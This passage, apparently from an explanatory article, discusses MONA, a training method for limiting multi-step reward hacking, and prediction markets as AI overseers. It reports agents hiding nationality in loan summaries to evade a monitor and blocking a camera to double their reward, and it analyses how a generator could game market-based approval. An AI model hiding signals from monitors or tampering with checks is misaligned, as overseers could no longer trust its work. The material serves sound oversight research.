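| Summarize a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary | The agent hints at nationality in the summary and makes nearly perfect decisions | The agent makes about 70% of decisions correctly, roughly the most possible without nationality |
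| Push one box into a hole that a camera watches | The agent blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes for a double reward | The agent pushes in one box |

In the first two tasks, both agents received the same reward for each step. Training differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps. In the loan task, a monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and both agents triggered it rarely, if ever. The researchers found the hidden hints by changing only the nationality on each application and seeing the ordinary agent's decisions get much worse. In one example, the agent described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

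*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for the camera task from the original project's published data on neural-network agents. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of trials, while the MONA agent never cheated and did what the designers intended in 99.9%. All three tasks are simple tests. The first two have only two steps and use agents based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, and the third takes place on a small grid.

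The overseer's approval has to depend on how good a step looks, not on what happens when someone carries it out. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the task after the agent's summary and used the resulting score as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model responded to the tone.

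Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with models that had learned to predict cheating and intended behavior. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of trials. Too little training may explain the low figure, since Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps and the original agents trained for about a million. The lack of cheating is also weak evidence, since an agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to learn how to cheat.

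MONA addresses the case where earlier steps have already made the final test unreliable. It doesn't prevent tricks that fit in a single step, such as polishing a finished report. Random tests address polishing, provided that the generator can't influence them. MONA also prevents the agent from learning good plans that the overseer can't follow, such as the one behind a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a blunder. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

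### A market as the overseer

A price can serve as the approval. After each step of a project, the laboratory would have the pricing models estimate the project's chance of success, and record that price as a reward before the next step begins. *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the paper, lists a prediction market among the acceptable sources of approval, as long as the approval doesn't depend on the real consequences of the step.

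However, traders try to forecast those consequences. Suppose a generator chooses an evaluation and then develops a method to pass it. If the evaluation is broad, half of the generator's methods pass, and the same half work. If it is narrow, 90% pass but only 30% work. A contract that pays when the method passes is correctly priced at 0.50 after the generator chooses the broad evaluation and at 0.90 after it chooses the narrow one. Training on the price therefore teaches the generator to choose the narrow evaluation, even though the laboratory rewards one step at a time without waiting for outcomes.

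This happens because, when a price correctly forecasts the sum of all later rewards, the approval term in the MONA formula equals the second term in the formula for ordinary reinforcement learning. Training then favors the same steps as training on outcomes would. The problem gets worse as traders become more accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the same danger in the loan task. Traders might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and predict a high reward without telling the overseer that the agent is cheating. The overseer would then approve the summary and unknowingly reinforce the cheating.

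A commenter on the blog post similarly objected that traders may correctly guess that an agent's steps will lead to whatever counts as a "good outcome" without understanding how. The commenter wouldn't use a market as an overseer because people often can't interpret markets. A reply cited the paper's discussion of the problem and conceded that, with a market, one can no longer say that individual people understand the strategy.

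This objection is strong when the contract depends on something the generator can influence, since traders profit from predicting an outcome correctly, whatever its cause. The laboratory can weaken the objection by making the contract pay out on a separate evaluation chosen after the project ends. If that evaluation passes only methods that work, the correct prices in the example would be about 0.30 for the narrow choice and 0.50 for the broad one. Traders could still foresee and reward a plan to defeat the separate evaluation.

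Another option is to require the overseer to understand a step before approving it. A second commenter suggested having two AI debaters argue about possible next steps in front of a person, who would mark down even a correct step if it relied on a leap they couldn't follow. AI pricing models could also give written reasons for their prices, and the overseer could reject a high-priced step if the reasons didn't make sense. This would restore some of MONA's protection, but the models may not have based their prices on the reasons they give. No experiment appears to have tested a market as the overseer.

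### When no outcome ever arrives

Some claims never resolve, such as a claim that a method would have prevented a failure in a model that nobody built. The simplest way to settle trades on such a claim is to pay traders according to the closing price, but then a trader who can move that price can profit from moving it.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) cites a replication market, reported in 2019, that correctly predicted 75% of outcomes. The replications took much longer than expected, so the organizers paid the traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected the replications to determine their payments, so the market's accuracy doesn't show that a market without outcomes would work.

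Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful design:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier reports and gives a probability.
2. After every report, the market stops with a small fixed probability.
3. The last *k* traders receive a flat fee.
4. Every earlier trader receives *r* · ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) · ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)), where *q* is the trader's report, *q*₀ is the report before it, and *r* is the final report.

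The market scores each trader against the final report instead of the outcome, because the last trader has seen everyone else's reports and should know the most. Suppose the learning-rate claim stands at 0.65 and a trader lowers it to 0.45. The trader gains 0.12 if the final report is 0.40, but loses 0.08 if later traders bring it back to 0.65.

A trader earns the most by reporting what it expects the final report to be, which may differ from what it believes. It may exaggerate, because its report influences later traders and agreement on an extreme probability pays more than agreement on a moderate one. The gap of *k* traders is meant to dilute this influence with new information. By the paper's formula, if each trader's private evidence points the right way 80% of the time, 21 later traders are enough to keep the expected final report within 0.01 of an earlier trader's belief. The number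 rises to 149 if the evidence is right only 60% of the time.

The guarantee of honest reporting depends on several assumptions:

- The traders are rational and indifferent to risk, and they all know this about one another.
- They start from the same beliefs about how likely the claim is and how reliable each kind of evidence is.
- Different private evidence leads to different probabilities, so later traders can work out what an earlier trader saw.
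- Once the truth of the claim is fixed, one trader's evidence gives no information about another's.
- Every trader's evidence has some minimum value, and no single piece is overwhelming.

Under these assumptions, no trader gains by lying if the others are honest. Traders could agree to repeat one number regardless of what they believe, but each would then earn zero because nobody improves on the previous report. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the design with real traders and call such tests the most important next step.

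The independence assumption fails when traders share an error. Suppose five copies of one model read a polished report, and each treats it as evidence that is right 80% of the time. Starting from 0.50, the first copy gives a probability of 0.80. The second treats the first copy's answer as independent evidence and gives 0.94, and the fifth gives 0.999. But all five have reacted to the same polish, and claims presented this way may be true only 8% of the time. In an ordinary market, the copies would usually lose money when the claim resolved, but this market rewards them for moving toward a final probability that contains the same error.

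A skeptical trader that lowers the price of a polished claim from 0.80 to its own estimate of 0.08 loses 1.54 if later traders restore the price to 0.80. If it were paid on the real outcome instead, it would expect to gain 1.22. A skeptic that expects others to restore the price therefore does best by repeating 0.80, which earns it nothing.

Using different models as traders helps at first, because their errors may be nearly independent. But the generator writes the evidence that all the traders read, and training it on the final price reinforces whatever raises that price, including any polish that raises most traders' estimates. The traders' errors therefore become more alike as training goes on. The paper's model does not include a party that writes the traders' shared evidence and is trained on the final price.

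Srinivasan and colleagues mention that an organizer with *k* trusted participants can place them last. A laboratory could use reviewers who have run their own partial test and so don't depend on the generator's report. If the reviewers brought the polished claim's price down to 0.10, the skeptic would gain 1.14, and the traders who had pushed the price up would lose.
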